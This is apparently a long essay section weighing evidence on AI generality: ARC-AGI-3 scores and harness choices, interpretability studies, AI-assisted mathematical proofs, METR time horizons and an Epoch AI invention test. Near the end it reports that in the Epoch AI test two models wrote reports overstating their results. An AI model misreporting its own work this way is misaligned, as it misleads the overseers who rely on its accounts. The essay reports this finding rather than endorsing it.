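The foundation describes the games as "100% solvable by humans", meaning that at least two people completed each one. All ten people who tried r11l completed it, but only two of 14 completed bp35. On the 25 public games, which are easier than the hidden ones, people made 342 attempts and completed 145, or 42%. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) estimates that the average tester would have scored 48% on those games. The launch announcement's "Humans score 100%" is therefore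 true of people as a group, but a typical person would score much less. For anyone who defines AGI by the median human, as Genewein and colleagues do, the bar is well below 100%.

At first the foundation compared programs with the second-best player on each level. It later switched to the median player because it had found at least one level where an unlucky early choice could rule out the shortest solution. Suppose four people completed a level in 20, 30, 40 and 60 actions. The second-best took 30, and the median, which the foundation takes as the third of the four, is 40. A program that took 40 actions would have scored 56% under the old rule and gets 100% under the new one. The changes to the scoring raised actual scores by only about half a percentage point at the time.

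The median includes only people who completed the level. On a level that most people never finished, matching the median means doing better than most people.

### From under 1% to 99.9%

When ARC-AGI-3 came out, the highest score by a leading model was 0.50%. ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* examines 160 attempts by the next two models, which did no better. They often learned correctly what a single action did but misunderstood how the game as a whole worked.

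That changed within six months. These are scores on the hidden games set aside for testing commercial models:

| Reported in 2026 | Model | Standard harness | Provider's harness |
|---|---|---|---|
| March | Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.5% | – |
| July | GPT-5.6 Sol | 7.8% | – |
| July | Claude Opus 5 | 30.2% | – |
| September | GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| December | GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3% | 100% |
| December | Claude Fable 5.2 | 81.2% | – |
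| December | Gemini 4 Argon | 49.8% | 97.5% |

A harness is the software around a model during a test. It gives the model the problem and controls what the model can remember or use. The standard harness gives every model the same simple set-up. In July, OpenAI complained that this set-up discarded a model's private reasoning after every move, so GPT-5.6 Sol had to work out the game again each time from its past moves and some brief notes. When the record grew too long, the harness also dropped the oldest part.

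OpenAI ran Sol with two settings that it uses in its own products. One keeps the model's private reasoning from move to move, and the other summarises old material instead of deleting it. Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and it produced a sixth as much text. In a reply quoted in The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*, Chollet accepts general-purpose settings available to all of a company's customers, but rules out harnesses that are built for the benchmark or contain knowledge of its format.

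The foundation had good reason to set that limit. When it tested Claude Opus 4.6 with a harness that researchers had designed around a few of the public games, the model's score rose from 0% to 97.1% on a version of one game but stayed at 0% on another. The researchers had supplied a strategy that happened to suit the first game. *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public*, by Zeng, Wang and colleagues, reports a more general strategy. Their harness has the model write a game's rules as a program, check the program's predictions against what happens, and use the program to plan. This brought models from before Astra to about 99% on the public games. The models did the work on each game using a method that people had given them.

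The provider's harness for Astra contains no such advice. It keeps the model's reasoning and summarises long records, much as OpenAI had done for Sol. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives results for both harnesses, and the foundation's policy is now to report both. The foundation regards the standard harness as fairer for comparing companies, and believes that a future AGI should be able to solve the games with it.

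In *Astra's AGI score came from a harness, not the model*, Constantin (2026) points out that many reports compared Astra's 99.9% with Sol's 7.8%, although Astra used the provider's harness and Sol the standard one. She also notes that Astra scored 96.7% with the provider's harness and reasoning effort set to "none", far above its 62.7% with the standard harness and maximum effort. Both points are fair, but her title overstates the harness's effect. Sol still scored only 38.3%, on easier games, when it kept its reasoning and summarised its records, so the harness can't account for the rest of the difference.

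The provider's harness seems better for comparing models with people, because the human testers remembered what they had been thinking a move ago. With the standard harness, a model loses its train of thought after every move and has to rely on its notes. The standard harness score is useful for measuring how well a model takes notes, and Astra's 62.7% shows that it is still much worse at that than at playing the games.

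### An expectation that failed

Before the launch, the foundation expected that a program that completed a game would still need much more exploration, and therefore more actions, than a person. But with the provider's harness and maximum effort, Astra used fewer actions than the median human player on 96% of levels, and 51.7% fewer on average. The foundation now says that leading models tend either to misunderstand a game or to play it about as efficiently as people do.

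Astra's performance on unfamiliar games is some of the best evidence against the view that statistical programs can only repeat what they have practised. The designers made each game different from existing video games and from the others in the set, and they made the hidden games unlike the public ones. Astra learned the games in fewer actions than people needed, without any change to its weights.

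Astra's action count is weaker evidence of intelligence as Chollet defined it in 2019. His definition also accounts for what a system knew beforehand, and he wrote that a test like his should not be used on AI systems with more built-in knowledge than it assumes. Astra had trained on an enormous amount of material, which may have included many puzzles and games, and the action count doesn't adjust for that training. The human testers had also played games before, though far fewer than a model can read about. Nobody has worked out how much of Astra's speed comes from its training.

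The result also depends on which resource one counts. Astra's best run cost $18,817 for 55 games, or about $340 a game. The foundation paid its human testers about $13 for each game they attempted, before bonuses. Electricity equal to the energy a tester's brain used during a game would have cost less than a tenth of a cent.

The foundation calls Astra's result a major milestone but does not call Astra an AGI, because the games are small and closed, with fixed rules and a definite goal, whereas the real world is complex and open-ended. Sceptics often raise such objections only after a machine has passed, as Gilestro complains, but the foundation had said at the launch that a perfect score would not prove AGI. A program that can't learn a game ordinary people pick up in ten minutes lacks something that general intelligence needs, but a program that can learn it may still lack something else.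 According to Faisal, the foundation plans to release ARC-AGI-4 in early 2027, with tasks that require inventing new ideas rather than applying known ones.

### Symbols from a network

Astra invented a shorthand for its notes while playing. In a game with coloured mechanisms that change length, it recorded a plan as "extend8 to3; retract10 to2; shorten8 to1", where 8 and 10 stand for colours. In a separate test, where it could write and run code, it built a set of tools for each game. For tu93, it wrote one program to find routes through the maze, one for combat, one for the patrols and one to check its predictions against the screen.

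Gary Marcus, a cognitive psychologist who co-wrote *Rumors of AGI's arrival have been greatly exaggerated* with two other critics, has argued for years that AI needs symbolic world models, which are explicit descriptions of things and the rules they follow. In the Physics Forums thread *On Progress Toward AGI*, the user gleem quotes from Marcus's September 2026 post "Hot take on GPT-6 Astra". Marcus calls GPT-6 Astra impressive and probably a genuine advance, and finds it "extraordinarily vindicating" that an OpenAI product creates and manipulates symbolic world models.

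If Marcus's claim is that a system needs symbolic models to cope with unfamiliar situations, these games support it. Astra uses explicit symbols, and Zeng and colleagues got large gains by making earlier models do the same. But many people who wanted symbols in AI expected engineers to have to build them in, because a neural network would not develop them by itself. With the standard harness, Astra produced the shorthand even though nobody gave it a notation or a place to run code. That counts against a sharp division between programs that follow numbers and programs that reason with symbols, since a program of the first kind can learn to do what the second kind does.

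### Puzzles that grow by steps

Researchers can also test whether a program has more than familiarity with a problem by keeping the rules the same and making the problem longer. *The Illusion of Thinking* (2025), by Parshin Shojaee, Iman Mirzadeh and four other researchers at Apple, used four puzzles to do this. One was the Tower of Hanoi, in which the player moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, one disk at a time, never putting a larger disk on a smaller one. With *n* disks this takes at least 2^*n* − 1 moves, so 5 disks need 31 moves and 10 need 1,023.

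Reasoning models of the time, such as Claude 3.7 Sonnet, solved the small puzzles, but their accuracy fell to zero beyond a certain size. Near that size they began to write less reasoning, although they were not close to their output limit. Giving them the method in the prompt hardly helped. Claude could solve a Tower of Hanoi puzzle that takes 31 moves but failed a river-crossing puzzle that takes 11, perhaps because its training data contained far fewer examples of river crossing. Critics of language models took these results as proof that the models only appear to reason.

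Alex Lawsen replied within days in *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking*. He showed that some of the river-crossing puzzles the models failed had no solution. He also argued that the longest answers exceeded the models' output limit, and that the models did well when he asked for a short program that prints the moves.

The objection that some puzzles were impossible is decisive for those puzzles, but the objection about length is only partly right. At roughly 10 tokens a move, the Tower of Hanoi solution for 10 disks takes about 10,000 tokens, well within the limit of 64,000. The solution doesn't exceed the limit until there are 13 disks. Asking for a program instead of a list of moves avoids the hard part, which is carrying out the method without a mistake, since the method itself is in many textbooks. In *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking* (2025), Iñaki Dellibarda Varela and colleagues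 repeated the tests with solvable river crossings. Models solved crossings with more than 100 pairs of travellers, but still had trouble with the Tower of Hanoi at about 8 disks.

Small errors that accumulate over many moves can also cause a sudden collapse, without any sudden limit on reasoning. If a model gets each move right 99.9% of the time, it will complete 31 moves without a mistake 97% of the time, but 1,023 moves only 36% of the time. At 99% per move, the figures are 73% and practically zero. In *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (2025), Elliot Meyerson and colleagues reduced such errors by having several fresh copies of a small model, GPT-4.1-mini, vote on each move. The system solved the puzzle with 20 disks, which takes 1,048,575 moves, without an error. The prompt included the method, so this shows reliable execution rather than discovery.

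Newer models can also keep track of long tasks without a vote. In one ARC-AGI-3 game, Astra's notes at frame 708 still recorded the turn, the player's position and direction, and whether the player was carrying anything. Astra also had to discover the rules, unlike the Apple models.

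## What has been found inside trained programs

GPT-6 Astra's notes on the games it played were explicit rules and plans, but a program's notes need not reflect how it computes its answers. Researchers can also study the computation directly to find out whether fitting weights to data produces only surface correlations, such as which words tend to follow which, or also general procedures and models of whatever produced the data. By analogy, if Alice memorises routes and Beth learns the map, they drive the same way on familiar journeys, so we can't tell which is which by watching those journeys.

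Nothing inside a network is hidden, since its owner can print out every number. The difficulty is knowing what the numbers mean.

### Reading a network's activity and changing it

When a network runs, each layer turns the numbers it receives into new ones. These intermediate numbers, called activations, change with the input, whereas the weights stay fixed after training.

Probing tests whether the activations contain a particular fact. Researchers run the network on many inputs for which they already know the fact, then train a much smaller program, called a probe, to predict it from the activations alone. They test the probe on new inputs and compare its accuracy with that of a probe trained on the activations of an untrained network. This comparison is necessary because even a network with random weights preserves some information about the input, and a powerful probe may compute the fact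 from that information.

A probe can detect a fact in a network's activations even if the network doesn't use that fact. Similarly, someone could guess the weather from a shop's umbrella sales, but the till doesn't use the weather to add up a bill. Researchers therefore also intervene by changing the activations partway through a run, letting the remaining layers finish, and checking whether the output changes as it should if the fact were different. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) treats probes only as clues. It requires an explanation of a network's mechanism to make correct predictions about new examples and to be testable by interventions.

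*Evidence Integration in Large Language Models* (2026) shows why both steps matter. It searched two open models, Gemma-4-E4B and Llama-3.1-8B, for a pattern of activity that separated candidate answers that passed a check from those that failed. Strengthening the pattern in Gemma raised the share of answers it accepted from 37% to 53%, while a random change of the same kind raised it by only 1.5 percentage points. Strengthening the pattern in Llama had almost no effect. The paper concludes that the models differ more in whether they use this information than in whether they have it.

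### Addition on a circle

The clearest case of a general procedure comes from a very small network that Nanda, Chan and colleagues trained to add numbers modulo 113 (*Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, 2023). In this arithmetic, the numbers run from 0 to 112 and then start again, like the hours on a clock, so 100 + 50 gives 150 − 113 = 37. The network trained on 30% of the 12,769 possible pairs. It received each number as an arbitrary symbol, with no indication that 50 comes after 49.

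Nanda and colleagues worked out from the weights how the trained network adds. For 100 + 50, it does this:

1. It turns each number into an angle, by multiplying it by 14/113 of a full turn. For 100 this gives 12.389 turns, which points the same way as 0.389 of a turn, or 140.2°. For 50 it gives 70.1°.
2. It combines the two angles into their sum, 210.3°. The network represents an angle by its sine and cosine, so it needs the school formula cos(x + y) = cos x cos y − sin x sin y. Here that is (−0.77 × 0.34) − (0.64 × 0.94) ≈ −0.86, the cosine of 210.3°. A similar formula gives the sine.
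3. It scores every possible answer by the cosine of the difference between 210.3° and that answer's own angle. The angle for 37 is also 210.3°, so the difference is zero and 37 gets the highest possible score, 1.
4. It does the same with four other multipliers (35, 41, 42 and 52 in place of 14) and adds up the scores.

The last step is needed because the first circle hardly separates some answers. On that circle, 45 scores 0.998, almost as much as 37. If all five circles count equally, 37 scores 5 in total and 45 scores only about 1.4.

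Nanda and colleagues confirmed that the network relies on this procedure by altering its output. Removing any one of the five frequencies sharply increased the network's error, while removing everything except the five reduced it by 70%. The procedure also works for the roughly 8,900 pairs that were not in the training data, which the network could not have answered from memory.

The network developed this procedure during training. It soon got all the training pairs right, but it did badly on the other pairs for thousands more passes through the training data. After around 10,000 passes, its accuracy on the other pairs jumped to nearly 100%. Researchers call this delayed jump "grokking".

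The change inside the network was gradual. For the first 1,400 passes, the network memorised the training pairs, and removing the five frequencies did not harm its answers on them. Over the next 8,000 passes, the same removal did more and more harm, so the network was switching to the circular procedure, although its score on new pairs had barely changed. The score jumped only when the memorised answers faded, between about 9,400 and 14,000 passes. Nanda and colleagues attribute this to weight decay, a training setting that steadily shrinks the weights and so favours a compact procedure over a long list of answers. The score did not jump without weight decay or something like it.

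After 9,000 passes, the network could repeat its training examples and do little else. A critic testing it then might have called this a difference in kind, but more of the same training closed the gap. This is one example, on a task with a short exact solution, and it does not guarantee that other gaps will close. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) also cites work in which networks trained with different settings learned different mechanisms for the same task.

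### A board recovered from moves

*Emergent World Representations* (Li, Hopkins and colleagues, 2022) describes Othello-GPT, the classic experiment on whether a network can learn a model of something outside itself, rather than just a procedure such as addition. In Othello, two players take turns placing discs on a board of 64 squares, and each move flips the opponent's discs that it traps in a line. Li and colleagues trained a small language model on 20 million games of random legal moves. The model received each game only as a list of squares, such as C5 or F4, without a board or the rules, and had to predict a legal next move.

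The program's first choice of move was illegal only 0.01% of the time. To check whether it had memorised sequences of moves, Li and colleagues trained another copy without any of the games that began with one particular opening move out of the four possible, which removed a quarter of all possible games. That copy still chose illegal moves only 0.02% of the time when tested on the usual mix of games.

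They then trained probes to identify whether each square was empty, black or white. The best probe misclassified about 1.7% of squares, compared with about 26% for an untrained network. Linear probes, which just add up weighted activations, misclassified more than 20%. Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023), in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, found that this was largely because of how the squares were labelled. Linear probes do well when trained to identify which discs belong to the player whose turn it is, rather than which are black.

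Li and colleagues also altered the model's activations until the probe's output showed one disc changed. They then let the model finish its computation and compared its predictions with the moves that would be legal on the altered board. The model averaged 0.12 errors per position, counting both missed legal moves and illegal ones, compared with 2.68 without the edit. The edit worked just as well for positions that can't arise in any legal game, where the average fell from 2.59 to 0.06. A model that had learned only which moves tend to follow which would have had no basis for predicting the legal moves in those positions.

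Yuan and Søgaard (2025), in *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, repeated the work with seven language models and recovered the board with up to 99% accuracy. In Othello, therefore, learning to predict yields more than surface correlations. How much a model can use its representation of the board is a separate question.

### Orbits without gravity

Kepler could predict planets' positions from the shapes of their orbits. Newton's law of gravity explained those shapes and also applied to problems Kepler's ellipses did not cover. In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) asked whether a network that learns to predict orbits also learns Newton's law.

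Researchers simulated 10 million solar systems and trained a network of 109 million weights to predict where each planet would be next. It scored above 0.9999 on a measure of fit where 1 is the maximum, even for solar systems that weren't in its training data. They then trained it a little further to predict the force on a planet, using the true force at 1% of the points in our own solar system. It predicted the forces poorly, although a network that already represented masses and distances should have needed few examples.

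To see what law the network was following, Vafa and colleagues trained it to predict the size of the force in thousands of solar systems, then used a program to search for a formula that fit its predictions. Newton's law says that the force is proportional to the product of the two masses divided by the square of the distance between them. The search returned a different formula for each of five samples, and all were nonsense. One made the force proportional to cos(cos(2.19 × m₁)), where m₁ is one of the masses, so distance had no effect. When they gave a simple method the true masses, positions and velocities, the same search found Newton's law every time, so the test was fair.

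Vafa and colleagues think that probes can miss this kind of failure. Many facts may be readable from a network's activations, and a probe doesn't show which ones the network will use when it learns something new. The researchers also tested Othello models this way. After further training to draw the board, a model often got some discs wrong, but the board it drew still had exactly the same legal moves as the real one. The model seems to have kept as much information about the board as its original task required.

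The Othello models had learned an incomplete version of the board, but it still helped with a new task. In another of Vafa and colleagues' tests, models had to identify which colour had more discs. A model with no earlier training reached 75% accuracy, and one already trained to predict moves reached 96%.

A smaller test used three leading models of mid-2025, o3, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Each received 450 positions of a planet, with the size of the force at ten of them, and had to predict the force at the rest. The prompt didn't say that the numbers were forces. Most of the answers were poor. Any of these models could have stated Newton's law, but they didn't apply it to the unlabelled data. Those models are now well out of date, and the test covered only five solar systems.

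In *From Kepler to Newton*, Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026) found why the orbit network had failed. Vafa and colleagues had divided each coordinate into 7,000 intervals and given each interval an arbitrary code, so the network started training with no information about which intervals were close together. Even after the network had trained on 20 billion tokens, a linear probe recovered the positions only roughly, with a fit of 0.86. Without a good map of positions, a network can't work out the distances that gravity depends on.

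Liu and colleagues made three changes. They gave the network the coordinates as ordinary numbers, and they added noise to the training data so that small errors would not build up over a long prediction. With these two changes, the network fitted ellipses to the orbits, as Kepler did. Third, they limited the network's input to the last few positions instead of the whole history, so it could no longer fit a long curve, and its activations came to represent Newtonian forces.

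The repaired network is still a number-following program, so the orbit experiment shows a weakness of one design rather than a limit on all such programs. But Liu and colleagues already knew Newton's law. They chose the short history because the law needs only a planet's current position and velocity, which two recent positions supply. In a field where nobody knows the law, researchers would have to try several designs and find some other way to recognise the right one.

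### The same picture from two networks

Vafa and colleagues showed that a program can make excellent predictions despite having a poor internal model. *Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning* (Kumar, Clune and colleagues, 2025) goes further by comparing two networks that give the same output for every possible input.

Each network draws a single picture of a skull by taking in the coordinates of each point and outputting its colour. The first network came from Picbreeder, a website where visitors bred pictures by repeatedly choosing the ones they liked from random variations. Kumar and colleagues trained the second in the ordinary way, starting with random weights and adjusting them until the network reproduced the first one's skull.

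Kumar and colleagues could also draw what every unit in the networks computes, because the whole input is a flat picture. In the bred network, left-right symmetry appears early, and separate units correspond to features such as the eyes and mouth. In the trained network, the units form a disorderly patchwork, and the two sides don't match until the last layer. Changing one weight in the bred network might open the skull's mouth or make it wink, while changing one in the trained network smears the picture. The researchers call the trained network's organisation fractured, because the network does one job in several unconnected ways, and entangled, because jobs that should be separate interfere with each other.

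They suspect that language models have the same problem. GPT-3 correctly added three pencils, two pens and four erasers, but in all three trials it counted three chickens, two ducks and four geese as ten animals. It apparently had no single way of adding for all kinds of object. They also cite an analysis which found that Othello-GPT updates its board using a large set of local rules, many of which apply only to particular squares. So the board that Li and colleagues found is real, but the model doesn't update it with anything like the short rule a human player learns.

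GPT-4 counted the animals correctly. Kumar and colleagues reply that the disorder may still be there, since the network trained to draw the skull also produces a perfect image. That is logically right, but it means that better behaviour can never count against their hypothesis, and only inspecting the network can test it. They do make one prediction about behaviour, that disorder would do most harm where training data are sparse, at the edge of human knowledge. The new mathematical proofs and Astra's success at unfamiliar games suggest that any disorder in current models is less harmful there than they feared.

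The network that draws the skull is also a very limited model of a language model. It gains nothing from treating the skull's two sides as one when it draws only one picture, but a network might if it had to draw a million skulls. Kumar and colleagues raise this possibility and leave it open. They do show that identical behaviour doesn't imply an identical mechanism, so matching a person's behaviour would not make a program an emulation of her brain.

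### Addition and rhyme in a commercial model

One way to check whether a real language model is fractured in this way is to look at how it does arithmetic. In March 2025 a team at Anthropic traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model from the previous year, adds 36 and 59. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) describes how the team built a more readable stand-in for the model out of 30 million "features", units that each become active for one recognisable thing, such as a number ending in 6. The team used the stand-in to identify features that may have led to an answer, then tested this by changing those features in Haiku itself.

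Haiku adds 36 and 59 along two paths at once. One estimates that the sum is near 92. The other uses only the last digits, 6 and 9, and a memorised table to find that the sum ends in 5. Together, these give 95. When the researchers asked Haiku how it had got the answer, it described carrying the one, as schools teach. It had learned to explain addition from people's explanations, which describe a different method from the one it had learned to use.

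The two paths together make a sound method, since the answer is right whenever the estimate is off by less than 5, though Kumar and colleagues count this as another patchwork of heuristics. The feature for 6 plus 9 was also active in many other contexts. One was a table of astronomical observations, where a measurement started at minute 6 and usually lasted about 39 minutes, so the next number was 45. Another was a reference to volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*, where adding 36 to 1959, the year before the journal began, gives the year of publication, 1995. When the researchers replaced the feature with the one for 9 plus 9, Haiku gave 1998. This is the opposite of GPT-3's trouble with chickens, because Haiku uses the same piece of arithmetic for several unrelated subjects.

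The team also studied how Haiku writes rhymes. After a first line ending in "grab it", Haiku wrote a second line ending in "rabbit". Features for "rabbit" and "habit" were already active at the line break, before Haiku had written any of the second line. When the researchers suppressed "rabbit" at that point, Haiku wrote a different line ending in "habit". In 25 other poems, they inserted a word they had chosen at the same point, and in 70% of cases Haiku wrote a line that ended with it. Training on the next token therefore produced a mechanism that prepares for a token several words ahead.

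These are hand-picked successes. Lindsey and colleagues say their method gives a satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they try, and even then it captures only a small part of what the model does. They found planned words in only about half the poems. In the others, Haiku may not have planned ahead, or the stand-in may have lacked the features that would reveal a plan.

### What one mechanism says about the whole

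The edited Othello boards and the inserted rhymes count against the claim that a language model contains only surface correlations, but each finding refutes it only for the case studied.

Inspection is much less able to show that a system is general. The network that adds on a circle has a procedure that is general in the strict sense that it works for every possible input, but the network is as narrow as Deep Blue because it can only add modulo 113. No single mechanism reveals how many kinds of task a system can do or learn. A complete account of every mechanism might, but nobody has one for any commercial model. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of this research, warns that the gap between what models can do and what people understand about how they do it may widen as models grow.

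People multiply with memorised tables and judge distances by rules of thumb, so finding similarly clumsy mechanisms in a model does not prove that the model is narrow. A critic still has to show which tasks those mechanisms prevent it from doing.

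## What AI systems do outside tests

People also use AI systems on problems they simply want solved. Nobody chose these problems to suit a machine, so a success is unlikely to come from the quirks of a benchmark. But real work has no controls, users publicise successes more readily than failures, and it is often unclear how much the AI system contributed to a result.

*Revisiting my master's thesis with AI* (Shepherd, 2026) summarises OpenAI's account of the Navier–Stokes proof, in which about 10,000 copies of an internal model worked at the same time, reached a proposed solution in 88 hours and spent another 17 hours putting it into a form that a computer could check. The mathematician Tristan Buckmaster then questioned whether OpenAI's work had drawn on private sessions he and the number theorist Levent Alpöge had with Codex, the company's coding agent. If it had, some of the ideas came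 from people, and outsiders cannot easily measure how many.

### The Riemann hypothesis

In November 2026 Alpöge, who works at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he had found with Claude. The hypothesis, which Bernhard Riemann proposed in 1859, concerns how evenly the prime numbers are spread, and it was the most famous open problem in mathematics. Aaronson (2026) gives a simple version in *The stochastic parrots have apparently proved the Riemann Hypothesis*. If each whole number x above 1 had a probability of 1/ln(x) of being prime, where ln is the natural logarithm, adding up these probabilities would give an expected number of primes up to any limit n. According to the hypothesis, the true number differs from this by at most about √n, apart from a factor that grows very slowly.

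For n = 1,000,000, the probabilities add up to about 78,627, which is 129 more than the actual number of primes, 78,498. For comparison, √n is 1,000. A computer can make this comparison for one limit at a time, whereas the proof covers all of them.

Alpöge didn't publish a paper that people could read, because a draft in ordinary prose had run past 250,000 pages. He released 17 million lines of code in Lean, a language for writing proofs so precisely that a program can check every step. The Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certifies the proof on four grounds:

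1. The formal statement means what mathematicians mean by the Riemann hypothesis.
2. The code compiles without errors.
3. The code proves exactly that statement.
4. Every step is valid.

The third check guards against a program proving something subtly different from what its title states. Two independent tools compared Alpöge's theorem with the statement in Mathlib, Lean's shared mathematics library, and found that they matched. For the fourth check, volunteers ran several proof checkers written by different people in different programming languages.

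It is harder to establish how much Alpöge contributed. *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes his account. He says he planned to combine two ideas that worked in a simplified setting and identified the corresponding situation in the real problem, after which Claude "far outpaced" him. The proof derives from a method that had settled a similar question about polynomials. That method counts how many times over a polynomial is zero at a point, which has no obvious equivalent for whole numbers. The proof imitates this count with a long chain of transformations called theta lifts, and Claude suggested the chain's length.

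Marcus (2026) concludes in *Levent Alpöge has solved the Riemann Hypothesis with the help of Claude!* that current AI could not have done this alone. Anthropic's report in August gives him some support: Claude had been unable to prove the hypothesis when asked, though it produced a new partial result. But the two attempts are not a controlled comparison, because Alpöge's timeline starts with a result that OpenAI published in October, which Claude did not have in August.

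### The permanent and the determinant

Three days after Alpöge's announcement, Anthropic and OpenAI released separate proofs of VP ≠ VNP, which the computer scientist Leslie Valiant conjectured in 1979. The conjecture is about two ways of getting a number from a square table of numbers. For a table with a and b in the top row and c and d below, the determinant is ad − bc and the permanent is ad + bc. For larger tables, both add up one product for every way of picking one entry from each row and column, but the determinant gives half the products a minus sign.

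A table with 20 rows and 20 columns has about 2.4 billion billion such products. The minus signs allow a shortcut, so a computer can find the determinant in a few thousand steps. If the rows are workers, the columns are jobs, and each entry is 1 if the worker can do the job and 0 if not, the permanent is the number of ways to give every worker a different job. Valiant conjectured that the permanent has no comparable shortcut. Computational Complexity's *VP ≠ VNP* (2026), a blog post by the computer scientist Lance Fortnow, explains that Anthropic's proof confirms this for any method built from additions and multiplications. The number of steps in any such method must grow faster than any fixed power of the table's size.

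People seem to have contributed much less to the claimed proof that VP ≠ VNP. *Claude Claims a Proof of VP ≠ VNP, Valiant's 47-Year-Old Conjecture* (Faisal, 2026) reports that an internal research version of Claude found the proof, wrote the 70-page paper and produced some 73,000 lines of Lean, while Anthropic's researchers helped with the presentation. On the same day, three computer scientists posted a faster way to find the network with the lowest total weight that connects a set of points, a problem open for decades. *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen* (Aaronson, 2026) quotes their statement that the main ideas were "entirely generated by AI", in this case GPT-6.2 Astra. The three scientists checked and simplified its work.

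*Quanta Magazine* draws a similar contrast, according to Torres (2026), in *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean*. Alpöge worked with Claude for months, but most of the 377 results OpenAI released in October each came from a single prompt. Marcus may be right that the Riemann proof needed an expert guide, but many other proofs evidently did not, even if people still decided which problems to try.

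### Whether this is only recombination

Critics often say that statistical programs only recombine what they were given, and in one sense this describes the VP ≠ VNP proof quite well. The proof splits the problem into two cases and handles one by diagonalisation, a nineteenth-century technique that Aaronson calls "the oldest trick in the book". But mathematicians also combine known ideas. Computational Complexity's *AI, Math, the document-drop. Non-Tech Thoughts* (2026) mocks the double standard by saying that AI is "merely combining known ideas", unlike most mathematicians, and then admitting that this is a joke.

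These proofs refute the claim that a program cannot produce knowledge its training text lacked. The programs also did not just follow expert opinion. For decades researchers had wondered how fast the work of multiplying two n-by-n matrices must grow with n. Aaronson (2026), in *HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT*, recalls that colleagues were extremely confident the answer was n², but OpenAI's system proved that it is n^2.25.

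It remains open whether AI can invent deeply new concepts. Marcus wrote two days after the Riemann announcement that he had heard of no new techniques in the proof. Alpöge does describe new ideas, but Maier (2026), in *A Claimed Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis in 17 Million Lines*, says that nobody, including Alpöge, can yet explain the argument from beginning to end. The P versus NP problem may be a better test, because theorists have shown that several standard kinds of argument cannot settle it. In Computational Complexity's *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears the Crown* (2026), Fortnow predicts that neither people nor machines will settle it in his lifetime. He compares using language models on it to getting many cavemen to cooperate on reaching the moon.

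De Toffoli and Duede, in *AI's Riemann "proof" is an empty triumph*, object that a proof should give people insight, which 17 million lines of code do not. This is a serious objection about what mathematics would lose, but it has little bearing on the machine's ability, because people had failed to prove the hypothesis for 167 years by any argument, elegant or not.

Marcus compares the result to Deep Blue's victory, a feat of brute force that did not carry over to much else. The comparison fails in one respect, because Deep Blue could only play chess, whereas GPT-6.2 Astra, which supplied the ideas for the network problem, also writes software and learns the ARC-AGI-3 games. His stronger argument is that Lean can check whether a proof is right, while hardly anything outside mathematics can be checked so exactly. A program can make thousands of attempts at a proof and use Lean to reject the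 bad ones, but it can't negotiate a contract that way.

### Long tasks and reliable ones

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, measures progress on a wider range of work, most of it software. Its tasks are still tests, but they resemble paid work more than puzzles do. METR first records how long skilled people take to do each task. It then runs a model on the same tasks and finds the length at which the model succeeds half the time, which it calls the model's time horizon. A model with a two-hour horizon has an even chance at a task that takes a skilled person two hours, though the model itself may take minutes.

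*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* (METR, 2026) reports horizons of up to 27 hours for public models, on new and harder tasks with checkable answers. The longest horizon in March 2025 was about an hour. Horizons have been doubling about every 3.6 months, or roughly tenfold a year.

An even chance of success is too low for most jobs. METR's *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025) found that models reached 80% success only on tasks about a fifth as long. METR fits the success rates with the same kind of curve that turned the spam filter's score into a probability. If the 2025 ratio still applied, the curve for a 27-hour horizon would be

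success rate = 1 / (1 + (task length in hours / 27)^0.86)

and it would give these lengths:

| Success rate required | Longest task |
|---|---|
| 50% | 27 hours |
| 80% | 5.4 hours |
| 95% | 53 minutes |
| 99% | 8 minutes |

Only the first row is a measurement. The last two rows are especially uncertain, because a few badly written tasks can distort the estimated failure rate on short tasks. Still, a model that can sometimes complete a task that would take a specialist more than three days may be dependable only on tasks that would take the specialist minutes.

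*Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (2026) estimates how often OpenAI's agents complete real work for its researchers without help. For tasks that would take a person two to four hours, the estimate was 46% in October, up from 23% in March. The curve above predicts about 87% for a three-hour task. The comparison is rough, because the models differ and OpenAI's researchers chose which tasks to hand over. But a gap that large suggests that success on well-specified tasks overstates what agents can do in a real workplace, where instructions may leave out things that every colleague knows.

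OpenAI's results also depend heavily on the type of work. The agents succeeded 79% of the time at monitoring training runs, but 25% of the time at writing the code that serves models to users. An average across all tasks would be of little use to a manager deciding whether to hand over a particular one.

### Inventing a method

Roitblat argued that machine learning works only after people have structured the problem. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, tested something close to this in *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (2026). It asked two models to invent an AI training method as good as one that human researchers had recently found but the models had not seen. The models could spend thousands of dollars on experiments. GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15% of the human method's gain and Claude Fable 5 achieved 2%, and both wrote reports that overstated their results.

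This is good evidence for Roitblat's view of mid-2026 models. The goal was clear and the results were measurable, so the models didn't fail because the task was vague. They had to decide which ideas were worth an expensive experiment, without a tool like Lean to show immediately when a line of thought was wrong. Two newer models did better without fully solving the task, but they already knew of the human method, so their results don't show whether they could have invented it. Epoch AI will need a new method that the models don't know each time it repeats the test, and one test of one method cannot show how often models fail at invention.

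### Streets and kitchens

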